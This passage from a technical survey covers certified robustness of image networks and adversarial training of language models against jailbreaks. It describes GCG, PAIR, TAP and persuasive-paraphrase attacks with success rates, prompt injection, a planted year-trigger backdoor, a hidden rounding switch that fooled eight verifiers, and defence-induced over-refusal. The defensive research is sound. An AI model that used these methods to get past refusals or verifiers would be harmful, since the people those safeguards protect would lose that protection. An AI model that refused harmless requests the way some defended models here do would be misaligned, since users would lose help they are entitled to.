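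Branch and bound does this step by step. Suppose the verifier splits the example at x = 0.9, where the second unit switches on, and recomputes the ranges on each side. For x up to 0.9, the second and third units are inactive and the first outputs at most 0.05, so the margin is at least 0.5. For x above 0.9, the first two units are active and the triangle for the third is much smaller. The linear bound on b becomes 0.5 − 0.5x, which is at most 0.05, so the margin is again at least 0.5. This single split raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.9 to 0.5, which is exact.

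If one split had not been enough, the verifier could have split again at 0.85 and 0.95. The margin is a straight line on each of the four resulting pieces, so checking the end points gives its minimum, 0.5. Interval bounds on the same pieces give a lower bound of only 0, because they don't account for the shared x.

The same single split also reveals the error in the earlier network that PGD had little chance of finding. With a factor of 40, the lower limit is −1 at x = 0.9, and running the network there confirms the error.

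Mixed-integer programming, the method of Tjeng's group, leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose solver. An unstable unit with input z between l and u gets a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

These constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle from before. The solver therefore starts with a linear relaxation and fixes the values of a only where necessary.

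Tight values of l and u make a big difference. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with intervals, then use slower linear programs only for units that still look unstable. On one MNIST network this took an average of 3.5 seconds per digit, compared with 58 seconds when they computed the ranges over all possible images instead of just the ball.

An exact verifier is complete, meaning that if it runs to the end, it returns either a proof or an adversarial example. A verifier that relies on a relaxation alone is incomplete because it can leave images undecided. In practice, every complete verifier has a time limit and also leaves some images undecided. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

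### Proofs for adversarially trained networks

On small networks, exact verification can determine whether any perturbation in the ball causes an error. Tjeng and colleagues did this for all 10,000 MNIST test digits at ε = 0.1, using a PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units. PGD had found errors for 9.03% of the digits, but the true figure was 9.74%, so it had missed 71. The best earlier method could only show that the error was at most 15.41%.

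PGD missed more errors at larger radii. For one small network trained on a bound from a linear relaxation, at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of the digits, while the true figure was 48.98%. Most of the digits it missed had their nearest adversarial example close to the edge of the ball. A good attack can therefore underestimate the error by almost ten percentage points, though the gap may differ on adversarially trained networks, since a network trained on a bound is not a typical target for PGD.

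The results for larger adversarially trained networks are very different. *CTBENCH* trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 2/255. The network kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the benchmark's verifier, which combines relaxations with branch and bound, proved none of the first ten test images safe.

AutoAttack failed to break nearly three quarters of the test images, which suggests that the network is robust on many of them, although this is unproved. The ten failed proofs are not evidence that the network is fragile. The benchmark reports certified accuracy as approximately zero, but ten images are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if about 26% of the test set were provable within the time limit, all ten proofs would fail about one time in twenty on a random sample.

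Unstable units explain much of the difficulty. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture of 4,804 ReLUs. The network trained on a relaxation's bound had an average of 121 unstable units over the ball, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds per digit. The network trained on PGD had 546, and the solver needed 136 seconds. The quick bounds also ruled out only about three of the nine wrong answers in advance for the PGD-trained network, compared with between six and seven for the other.

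The PGD training loss does not favor networks with tight bounds, because it is measured at single points and is the same whether the ranges of the hidden units over the ball are narrow or wide. A network can keep its margin positive everywhere in the ball by having large positive and negative contributions cancel, as the three units in the example do, but bounds that are quick to compute don't account for this cancellation.

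*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) nevertheless reports high certification rates for a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, but at radii much smaller than the training radius. The network has about 191,000 parameters and was trained at ε = 8/255. With up to 60 seconds per image, linear bounds certified 94% of 512 test images at a radius of 0.001, 80% at 0.004 and 58% at 0.008 (about 2/255).

The table sets these results side by side. All five networks trained on PGD, and the last two columns are percentages unless marked otherwise.

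| Network | Images | Test radius | Accuracy under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, 400 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.1 | 90.97 | 90.26 |
| Small convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.1 | 95.90 | 92.79 |
| Seven-layer convolutional | MNIST | 0.1 | 98.97 | 0 of 10 images |
| Seven-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 72.41 | 0 of 10 images |
| 191,000 parameters | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | – | 58 |

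The MNIST rows isolate the effect of network size fairly well, because the images and radius are the same and the time limits are similar. The solver proved 92.79% of the digits robust for the small convolutional network. For the seven-layer network, a newer verifier tried ten digits and proved none of them robust.

The test and training radii matter too. A smaller test ball makes fewer units unstable. The network Deshmukh and colleagues tested had also been trained against perturbations about four times as large as the largest in their test, so its margin was probably wide enough to tolerate loose bounds. Wong and his co-authors likewise verified small MNIST networks at a third of the training radius. The choice of verifier can also change the result, which rose from 42% to 88% on a single network.

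The *Veriphi* figures need some caution, however. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, yet the reported 94% is higher than the clean CIFAR-10 accuracy of the much larger network from Mądry's group. The count may include images on which the network's answer is provably constant but wrong. By that measure, a network that gives every image the same label would score 100%. It is even stranger that, on MNIST, the certified share for an IBP-trained network rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, since any proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one. *Veriphi* also concludes that IBP training fails on CIFAR-10, but in *CTBENCH* an IBP-trained network reached 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255. The exact results on small MNIST networks are much better evidence that PGD-trained networks can be proved robust.

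### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by minimising a loss that depends on the bound. Let m̲ᵢ be the lower limit that IBP gives, over the whole ball, on the correct class's lead over class i. The IBP loss is the cross-entropy at these worst-case leads:

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} \exp(-\underline{m}_i)\Big).$$

If the small example is a two-class problem, its true minimum margin of 0.5 gives a robust loss of 0.47. PGD usually stays where the margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. The IBP lower bound of −1 on the margin gives a loss of 1.31. The training algorithm can compute the PGD loss, which is below the robust loss, and the IBP loss, which is above it, but not the robust loss itself.

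The two losses also push the parameters in different directions. From most starting points, PGD never activates the three hidden units, so training on its loss leaves them unchanged. The IBP loss depends on them regardless of where a search would start. But the IBP bound counts only the first and third units, which can lower the margin, and ignores the second, which cancels most of their effect. Training on it therefore shrinks the weights of the first and third units and steers the network away from solutions that rely on cancellation. This makes the network easy to verify but restricts what it can represent, which is probably one reason for its lower clean accuracy.

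At the start of training, the bounds are so loose that the full IBP loss is hard to minimise. Practitioners therefore start with a radius of zero and raise it gradually, often moving from the clean loss to the IBP loss at the same time. Kaulen and colleagues found this gradual move between losses important for IBP, although many later implementations had dropped it.

Tighter bounds usually do not make better training losses, at least for ℓ∞ balls. Networks trained on the looser interval bounds have tended to reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained on linear relaxations. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes them harder to minimise. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores.

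### Between an attack and a bound

Most of the best recent methods combine IBP with an attack. SABR first runs PGD, then applies IBP to a small box around the point the attack found. The box has radius λε, for some λ below 1, and the method places it entirely inside the ball.

In the example, if λ = 0.05 and the attack ends at 0.9, the box runs from 0.85 to 0.95. The interval bound on the margin over this box is 0, which is much closer to the true 0.5 than −1 is. If the attack ends at 0.3, all three units are inactive in the box, the bound is 1, and the loss misses the dip. The SABR loss can therefore be above or below the robust loss. TAPS makes a similar compromise inside the network. It uses IBP for the early layers and PGD for the later ones, so their errors partly cancel.

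MTL-IBP simply mixes the two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

In the example this comes to 0.31 + α, which equals the robust loss when α is about 0.16. Nobody knows the right α for a real image, and it would differ between images, so training uses a single value that works well overall.

None of these mixed losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the robust loss. This does not weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier computes them after training, and its proofs do not depend on how the network was trained.

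AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, changes the attack half of the mixture. It starts with an adversarially trained network, the teacher, and trains a second network of the same design, the student, on

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x+\hat\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

P stands for a network's class probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. PGD attacks the student, which is trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. This gives the student's scores a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.6 and another class 0.2, the student's scores for them should differ by log 3, about 1.1, whereas ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger difference.

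The attack on the student is essential. A CIFAR-10 student trained only to match a teacher on clean images, without the IBP term, had 0.52% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.48%.

The next table compares teachers and students under the full method, in percent. The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher.

| Images and radius | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
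|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

On MNIST, the student gains the certificate with almost no loss of accuracy. Its certified accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so the student is provably at least as robust as its teacher on the test digits.

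On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy, but its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.85 of a point. The teacher's true robust accuracy is at most 41.99%, and probably close to that, because AutoAttack is reliable on ordinary PGD-trained networks. The student is therefore probably less robust than the teacher, even though it has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy.

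Progress at this radius has been very slow. AD-CERT's 35.84% is the best result for a ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, but plain IBP, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.28% with careful tuning. AD-CERT scored 35.60% in a second comparison at the same setting, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, and that older methods are still among the best for some balances of clean and certified accuracy. They found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, and that every method did worse when they tuned it on separate images.

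The proportion of IBP in the mixture controls the trade-off. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05. As α decreased, clean and attacked accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. A little IBP is enough to keep a network verifiable, but with too little, the network becomes as hard to verify as its teacher.

### Certifying a smoothed classifier

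Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier built from the network, instead of bounding the network itself. Given a base network f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the class that f predicts most often. If f returns the top class with probability p_A and the next most likely class with probability p_B under this noise, then g gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this radius is about 0.64. The certificate covers g and not f, which may have adversarial examples right next to the image. Sampling cannot find the worst point in a ball, but it can estimate p_A and p_B, and the worst case for g follows from these two averages. Because they are estimates,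 Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, allow a 0.1% chance of certifying an image that is not robust. Smoothing works with networks of any size, and in 2019 they certified 56% of ImageNet test images and 58% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 image, that Euclidean ball contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2.3/255. Their improvement came from attacking g during training, by averaging the network's output over several noisy copies at each step of the attack. Ordinary adversarial training of f gave noticeably worse certificates.

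### What a certificate leaves out

Every certificate applies to one ball around one image, so it does not cover a rotation, or a sticker that completely changes a few pixels. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge critics' objections that real attackers need not stay inside the ball, and that many could not adjust every pixel separately, although the ball includes such changes.

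Certified accuracy is also measured on the test images. It estimates how often the network will be provably robust on similar images, but each new image needs its own proof. An operator could run a verifier on every input and withhold the network's answer when verification fails. This is practical with intervals, but hardly with a method that needs minutes per image. The correct label for a new input is also unknown, so the proof shows only that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong.

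A less obvious limit is that verifiers prove things about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Real computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built this sum into an MNIST network as a hidden switch. One version classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

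They then gave such networks to eight well-known verifiers, including the solver of Tjeng and colleagues and the verifier that *CTBENCH* uses. A verifier that covered every way of running the network should have certified nothing, but all eight missed both the switch that depended on precision and one that depended on the order of addition.

Somebody has to plant a switch like this, so the result matters most to people who verify a network they did not train. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so a certificate should still hold if its limit is well above zero, but might not if the limit is barely above zero. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and the order of operations when the network is in use, and having the verifier follow the same order.

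### Whether certificates are worth their cost

In 2023 the case against certified training looked strong. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) ran AutoAttack on networks trained with adversarial and certified methods. Certified training did worse on most tasks, both on clean images and under attack. On CIFAR-10 it trailed by up to 25 points in clean accuracy and 15 points in accuracy under attack. The one exception was MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, where the best certified method was more robust. They linked the gap to unstable units, which become more common as the radius grows and make the relaxations looser.

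Their comparison left out the mixed losses, which have reduced the gap considerably. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the AD-CERT student is 4 points behind its teacher under attack and 9.5 points behind on clean images. At 8/255, clean accuracy still drops about as much as it did in 2023.

Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates are worth pursuing because they end the contest between attackers and defenders. For years, better attacks kept lowering the accuracy under attack of Mądry's released MNIST network, but no attack inside the ball can lower a certified accuracy, apart from rounding errors. Mangal and colleagues admit that few practitioners use certified defences and that the practical effect of the research is unclear.

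Computing time is part of the reason. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at a single radius on CIFAR-10. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks ranked highest. They recommend designing networks that can be verified quickly, rather than giving the verifier more time to raise certified accuracy.

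Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy, robustness and easy certification need not conflict. If images of different classes are far enough apart, some classifier is accurate, robust and easy to certify through its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its scores can change. They show only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it. Results from SortNet, a network without ReLUs whose design keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1, are somewhat encouraging. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, both better than AD-CERT. At 2/255, though, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, about eight points lower than AD-CERT's. The best adversarially trained network on the public leaderboard, which is far larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images, has 73.71% accuracy under the strongest known attacks at 8/255, but none of that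 accuracy is certified.

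## Adversarial training of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training searches for jailbreaks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. The training loop is the same as for images, but the set of prompts it should search is much harder to define.

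### Why text has no perturbation ball

The main obstacle to finding attacks on language models with gradients is that tokens are discrete. A pixel can change by 1/255, so a small gradient step from one image leads to another image. A token can only be replaced by a different token, and a small step from its embedding does not produce one. The number of possible attacks is a lesser problem, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens, far fewer than the 10^3780 images in the usual CIFAR-10 ball.

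Defining distance is a worse problem, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. No radius measured in changed tokens therefore separates the prompts that should get the same answer from the rest.

A jailbreaker does not even have to preserve an input's meaning. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) contrast bounded image perturbations with jailbreaks, for which they write "All possible inputs allowed". They describe adversarial training of a language model as restricting what the model may output, instead of making it smooth around each input.

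The main methods share an objective, with small variations. Let x be a harmful request, h a harmful response to it and s a refusal:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(s\mid \hat x)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(h\mid \hat x)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

$$\hat x\in\arg\max_{x'\in A(x)}\log p_\theta(h\mid x').$$

The first expectation trains the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful response less likely on the attacked prompt. The second, taken over ordinary conversations, discourages the model from refusing everything. The attack searches the set A(x), and the methods differ most in this set. This is not strictly a single min-max problem, because the attacker only raises the probability of h, while the defender's objective also depends on s.

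Adversarial training has a weakness for language models that it does not have for image classifiers, because the objective specifies one harmful response and a model can produce countless others. Even finding the exact maximum over A(x) would limit only the probability of the response specified in the training data.

### Searching over token sequences

R2D2, a method from Mazeika and colleagues, searches over actual text. The attack it uses, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), proposes token replacements using gradients and then tests them. GCG took 20 minutes per prompt on one GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. Attacking eight prompts from scratch at each of 500 updates would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours.

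R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. Each update draws eight of them, improves them with five more GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the result. Every 50 updates, the algorithm restarts a fifth of the pool. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Reusing prompts saves compute but weakens the attack, because each place in the pool gets about 111 steps over the entire run, including restarts, while a typical evaluation runs 500 on a single prompt.

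The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of 400 harmful requests for which the attack got the model to comply. Zephyr 7B was trained from the same base model with a similar recipe, but without the attacks.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| GCG suffixes made on other models | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 58.8 | 48.0 |
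| TAP (the same, with a branching search) | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 nearly eliminates GCG, the attack it trained on, but barely affects TAP. GCG was stronger than PAIR before training and much weaker afterwards. The model seems to have learned to resist suffixes, which PAIR does not write. Gradient masking, which such a reversal would suggest in an image classifier, is probably not the main explanation, because suffixes made on other models, without R2D2's gradients, also fail.

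### Searching around the embeddings

The first thing a language model does with a token is to look up its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it in all later calculations. Between embeddings there is a continuum, so gradient steps work again. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore put a ball around the embedding E(v_i) of every token in the prompt:

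$$A(x)=\big\{\,(E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n) : \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i\,\big\}.$$

They search it with ten gradient steps. The radius is between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. Their first method, CAT, uses the objective above with a slightly different penalty on h. Their second, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. With p₀ for the model before training, it minimises

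$$\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(s\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(s\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(h\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

The loss is zero when the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful response is 1/(2β) larger than it was in the original model without an attack. Increasing this difference further does not reduce the loss.

Xhonneux and colleagues count forward and backward passes and estimate that their whole training takes 299 times less computation than R2D2. This figure favors their method, because it assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, four times the number Mazeika and colleagues give, and passes are a poor guide to hardware time. *MixAT* (2025), a later comparison of such methods, estimates 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on the same kind of model, which is still a large saving.

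Training on these unreadable inputs helps against readable ones. Xhonneux and colleagues found that resistance to text attacks rose on average for all five models they tried, although PAIR still often broke two of those trained with CAT. Robustness did not improve when they repeated the fine-tuning on one model without the attack, so the improvement depends on the perturbations. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, all variants of one small model.

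### Searching inside the network

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, move the attack deeper. Split the model into a first part f, which turns the prompt into activations (the numbers passed between layers), and a second part g, which turns those into a response. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,s_i\big),\qquad \delta_i\in\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,h_i\big).$$

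In practice they perturb four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the prompt.

Sheshadri and colleagues argue for attacking the activations because a search over inputs may never reach the input that matters. They cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and co-workers, who planted a behaviour in a model that appeared only when the prompt indicated a certain year. Adversarial training that did not find the trigger could even strengthen the behaviour. The small network posed the same difficulty, since PGD hardly ever reached its hidden error. An attack on the activations might switch the behaviour on without the trigger.

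On Llama 3 8B, they compared plain training on refusals with training that combined refusals, embedding attacks and activation attacks. The combination took nine times as much computation. It lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%, while the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. This comparison does not separate the effect of the activation attacks from that of the embedding attacks. They also found prompts by hand that still jailbroke the model.

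### What the embedding ball leaves out

The earlier points about attacks on images also apply to the embedding ball, which has more dimensions. In a typical model of this size, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt has 81,920, about 27 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Ten gradient steps cover this ball no better than they cover the ball around an image.

The perturbation ball contains hardly any text, so even a proof over the whole ball might cover only one prompt that a person could type, the original. If two token embeddings have average length and are roughly at right angles, as unrelated directions in so many dimensions tend to be, they are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times the radius. The ball around one token will therefore usually contain no other token. Every point in the ball also has the same number of tokens as the original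 prompt, so a prompt with an added suffix is outside the ball at any radius, as are most paraphrases.

The chain of bounds that holds for images does not extend from embeddings to text. Neither the embedding ball nor the set of real prompts contains the other, so the worst point in the ball may be far worse or far milder than the worst real prompt. Activation balls have the same problem, and it is even harder to tell which prompts would produce a given point in them.

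So the benefit against text attacks is an extrapolation, similar to the partial robustness that image classifiers show in norms they did not train on. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical account of this extrapolation. They prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs that falls as the training radius in embedding space grows. The proof uses a simplified transformer, with linear attention and a linear embedding, that performs linear regression on continuous inputs. This makes the mechanism plausible for real models but does not establish it, partly because continuous inputs lack the discreteness that makes text difficult. The bound also depends on how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches different directions, so the paper proposes penalising this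 unevenness, which improved the balance of robustness and usefulness in tests on six real models.

The extrapolation can also fail. *SecPO* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing for someone else. It tested six set-ups that used embedding attacks in training, varying where the perturbed slots went and how long the search ran, and none did better than training on a fixed collection of written injections. *SecPO* therefore went back to searching over text, and after about 30 training steps that search rarely found an injection that worked. This is evidence about the attack used in training, and the R2D2 table gives reason not to assume the result holds for other attacks.

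### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

*MixAT* puts the embedding balls in more useful places. It first paraphrases the harmful request, using a stock of 40 persuasion strategies, and then searches the ball around the paraphrase:

$$A(x)=\{\,x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

where R(x) is the set of paraphrases. Half the training batches use paraphrases and half use the plain request.

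The paper also reports how often at least one of its attacks succeeded, with direct requests counted as an attack. This is the right measure here, as it was for images. The table below gives percentages for Zephyr 7B models. The last column is the share the model answered of 250 harmless requests whose wording might look harmful.

| Training | GCG | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
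|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 0.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on suffixes stopped suffix attacks but let most paraphrases through, and training on paraphrases did the reverse. For both models, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of the requests. MixAT does far better, including against attacks it was not trained on, but GCG is still the most effective attack against it. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples made the model more resistant to GCG, but training cost nearly eight times as much.

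These percentages come from 40 harmful requests. MixAT's 15% is six of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 30%. Differences in set-up matter at least as much. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 48% for Mazeika and colleagues, 40% for Xhonneux and colleagues and 7.5% in *MixAT*, so a ranking from any single paper deserves some suspicion. Sampling adds another source of error. Mazeika and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, but deployed models usually choose with some randomness. When *MixAT* drew ten responses to each prompt, as an attacker could by repeating it, the chance of at least one harmful response grew with the amount of randomness, even though the average barely changed.

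Even a thorough search around the training requests leaves out requests of other kinds. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) targets this generalisation gap by trying to approximate the loss over the whole population of prompts. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found in theory and in practice that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones, but this result covers only suffix attacks.

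### Refusing harmless requests

The last column of the table shows a drawback of this robustness that mostly does not show up in standard benchmarks. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT lowered the MMLU score only from 60.8% to 59.1%, but it lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 98.0% to 40.0%.

Xhonneux and colleagues explain why benchmarks miss the damage. Chat models receive each message inside a template that marks who is speaking. Safety tests use the template and many knowledge tests leave it out, so a model can refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well. With the template on, R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely whether it could tell one. Polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models and traced it to training data in which almost every harmful request is a blunt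 command. The models had partly learned to refuse a grammatical form, which frustrates users with harmless requests and makes the refusals easy to bypass.

The trade-off can be adjusted to some extent. *MixAT* stores its changes to the model separately and can scale them up or down after training. Between half and full strength, the model kept most of its robustness and lost a little usefulness, and above full strength it began to refuse too much.

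### Classifiers that only looked robust

False robustness is as easy to produce in text as in images. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows this with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A common attack that replaces words with similar ones reduced its accuracy to 17.82%. The researchers then divided the classifier's scores by a number far below 1 before turning them into probabilities. This changes no prediction but pushes the probability of each predicted label close to 1. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 54.35%.

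The attack had failed because it evaluates each replacement by how much it changes the probability, and the probabilities no longer changed visibly. An attacker with access to the scores can reverse this by dividing them by a new number, chosen so that the confidence matches the error rate on ordinary reviews. The attacker then runs the attack on the rescaled copy and feeds the resulting reviews to the original classifier. Accuracy fell back to exactly 17.82%.

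Training can cause the same thing by accident. DDi, the corrected descent method of Latorre and colleagues, appeared to reach 56.54% accuracy under attack on this task, but dropped to 18.36% after rescaling. The cause was a step that normalises the length of the gradient. Adding that step to ordinary training, without attacks, gave an apparent 47.22%. Dividing the scores by 200 during training, which pushes the network to separate its classes more widely, did improve robustness. Accuracy under attack, measured after rescaling, rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by one point. The experiments cover only classifiers, but rescaling takes so little compute that any robustness test relying on output probabilities could include it.

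### Certificates for text

A certificate for text has to start from a set that contains all the texts it is meant to cover. In 2019 Robin Jia and co-workers built such sets for small classifiers. They listed the permitted substitutes for each word, enclosed the substitutes' embeddings in a box, and used interval arithmetic to bound the classifier's output over that box. The proof covers every combination of the listed substitutions but no other changes, such as reordering the sentence or adding a word.

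For chat models, the best-known proposal is erase-and-check, published by Aounon Kumar and co-workers in 2023, which certifies a filter in front of the model. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request without the suffix, so if the filter classifies that request as harmful, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through. Kumar and co-workers certified more than nine in ten of their harmful prompts this way.

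The certified set holds about 10^90 prompts for each request, but they all begin with the original request word for word, so a paraphrased request falls outside the set. Widening the set requires many more checks. If the attacker may insert the extra tokens anywhere, a 100-token prompt needs about 167,000 checks for three inserted tokens and more than 10^20 for twenty. Each additional check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt.

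*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a randomised defence against jailbreaks that borrows the idea of smoothing. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough characters of the suffix have changed. This assumption is reasonable for GCG suffixes, which are brittle strings of odd tokens, but it has little support for persuasive paraphrases, which remain readable with a tenth of their letters wrong.
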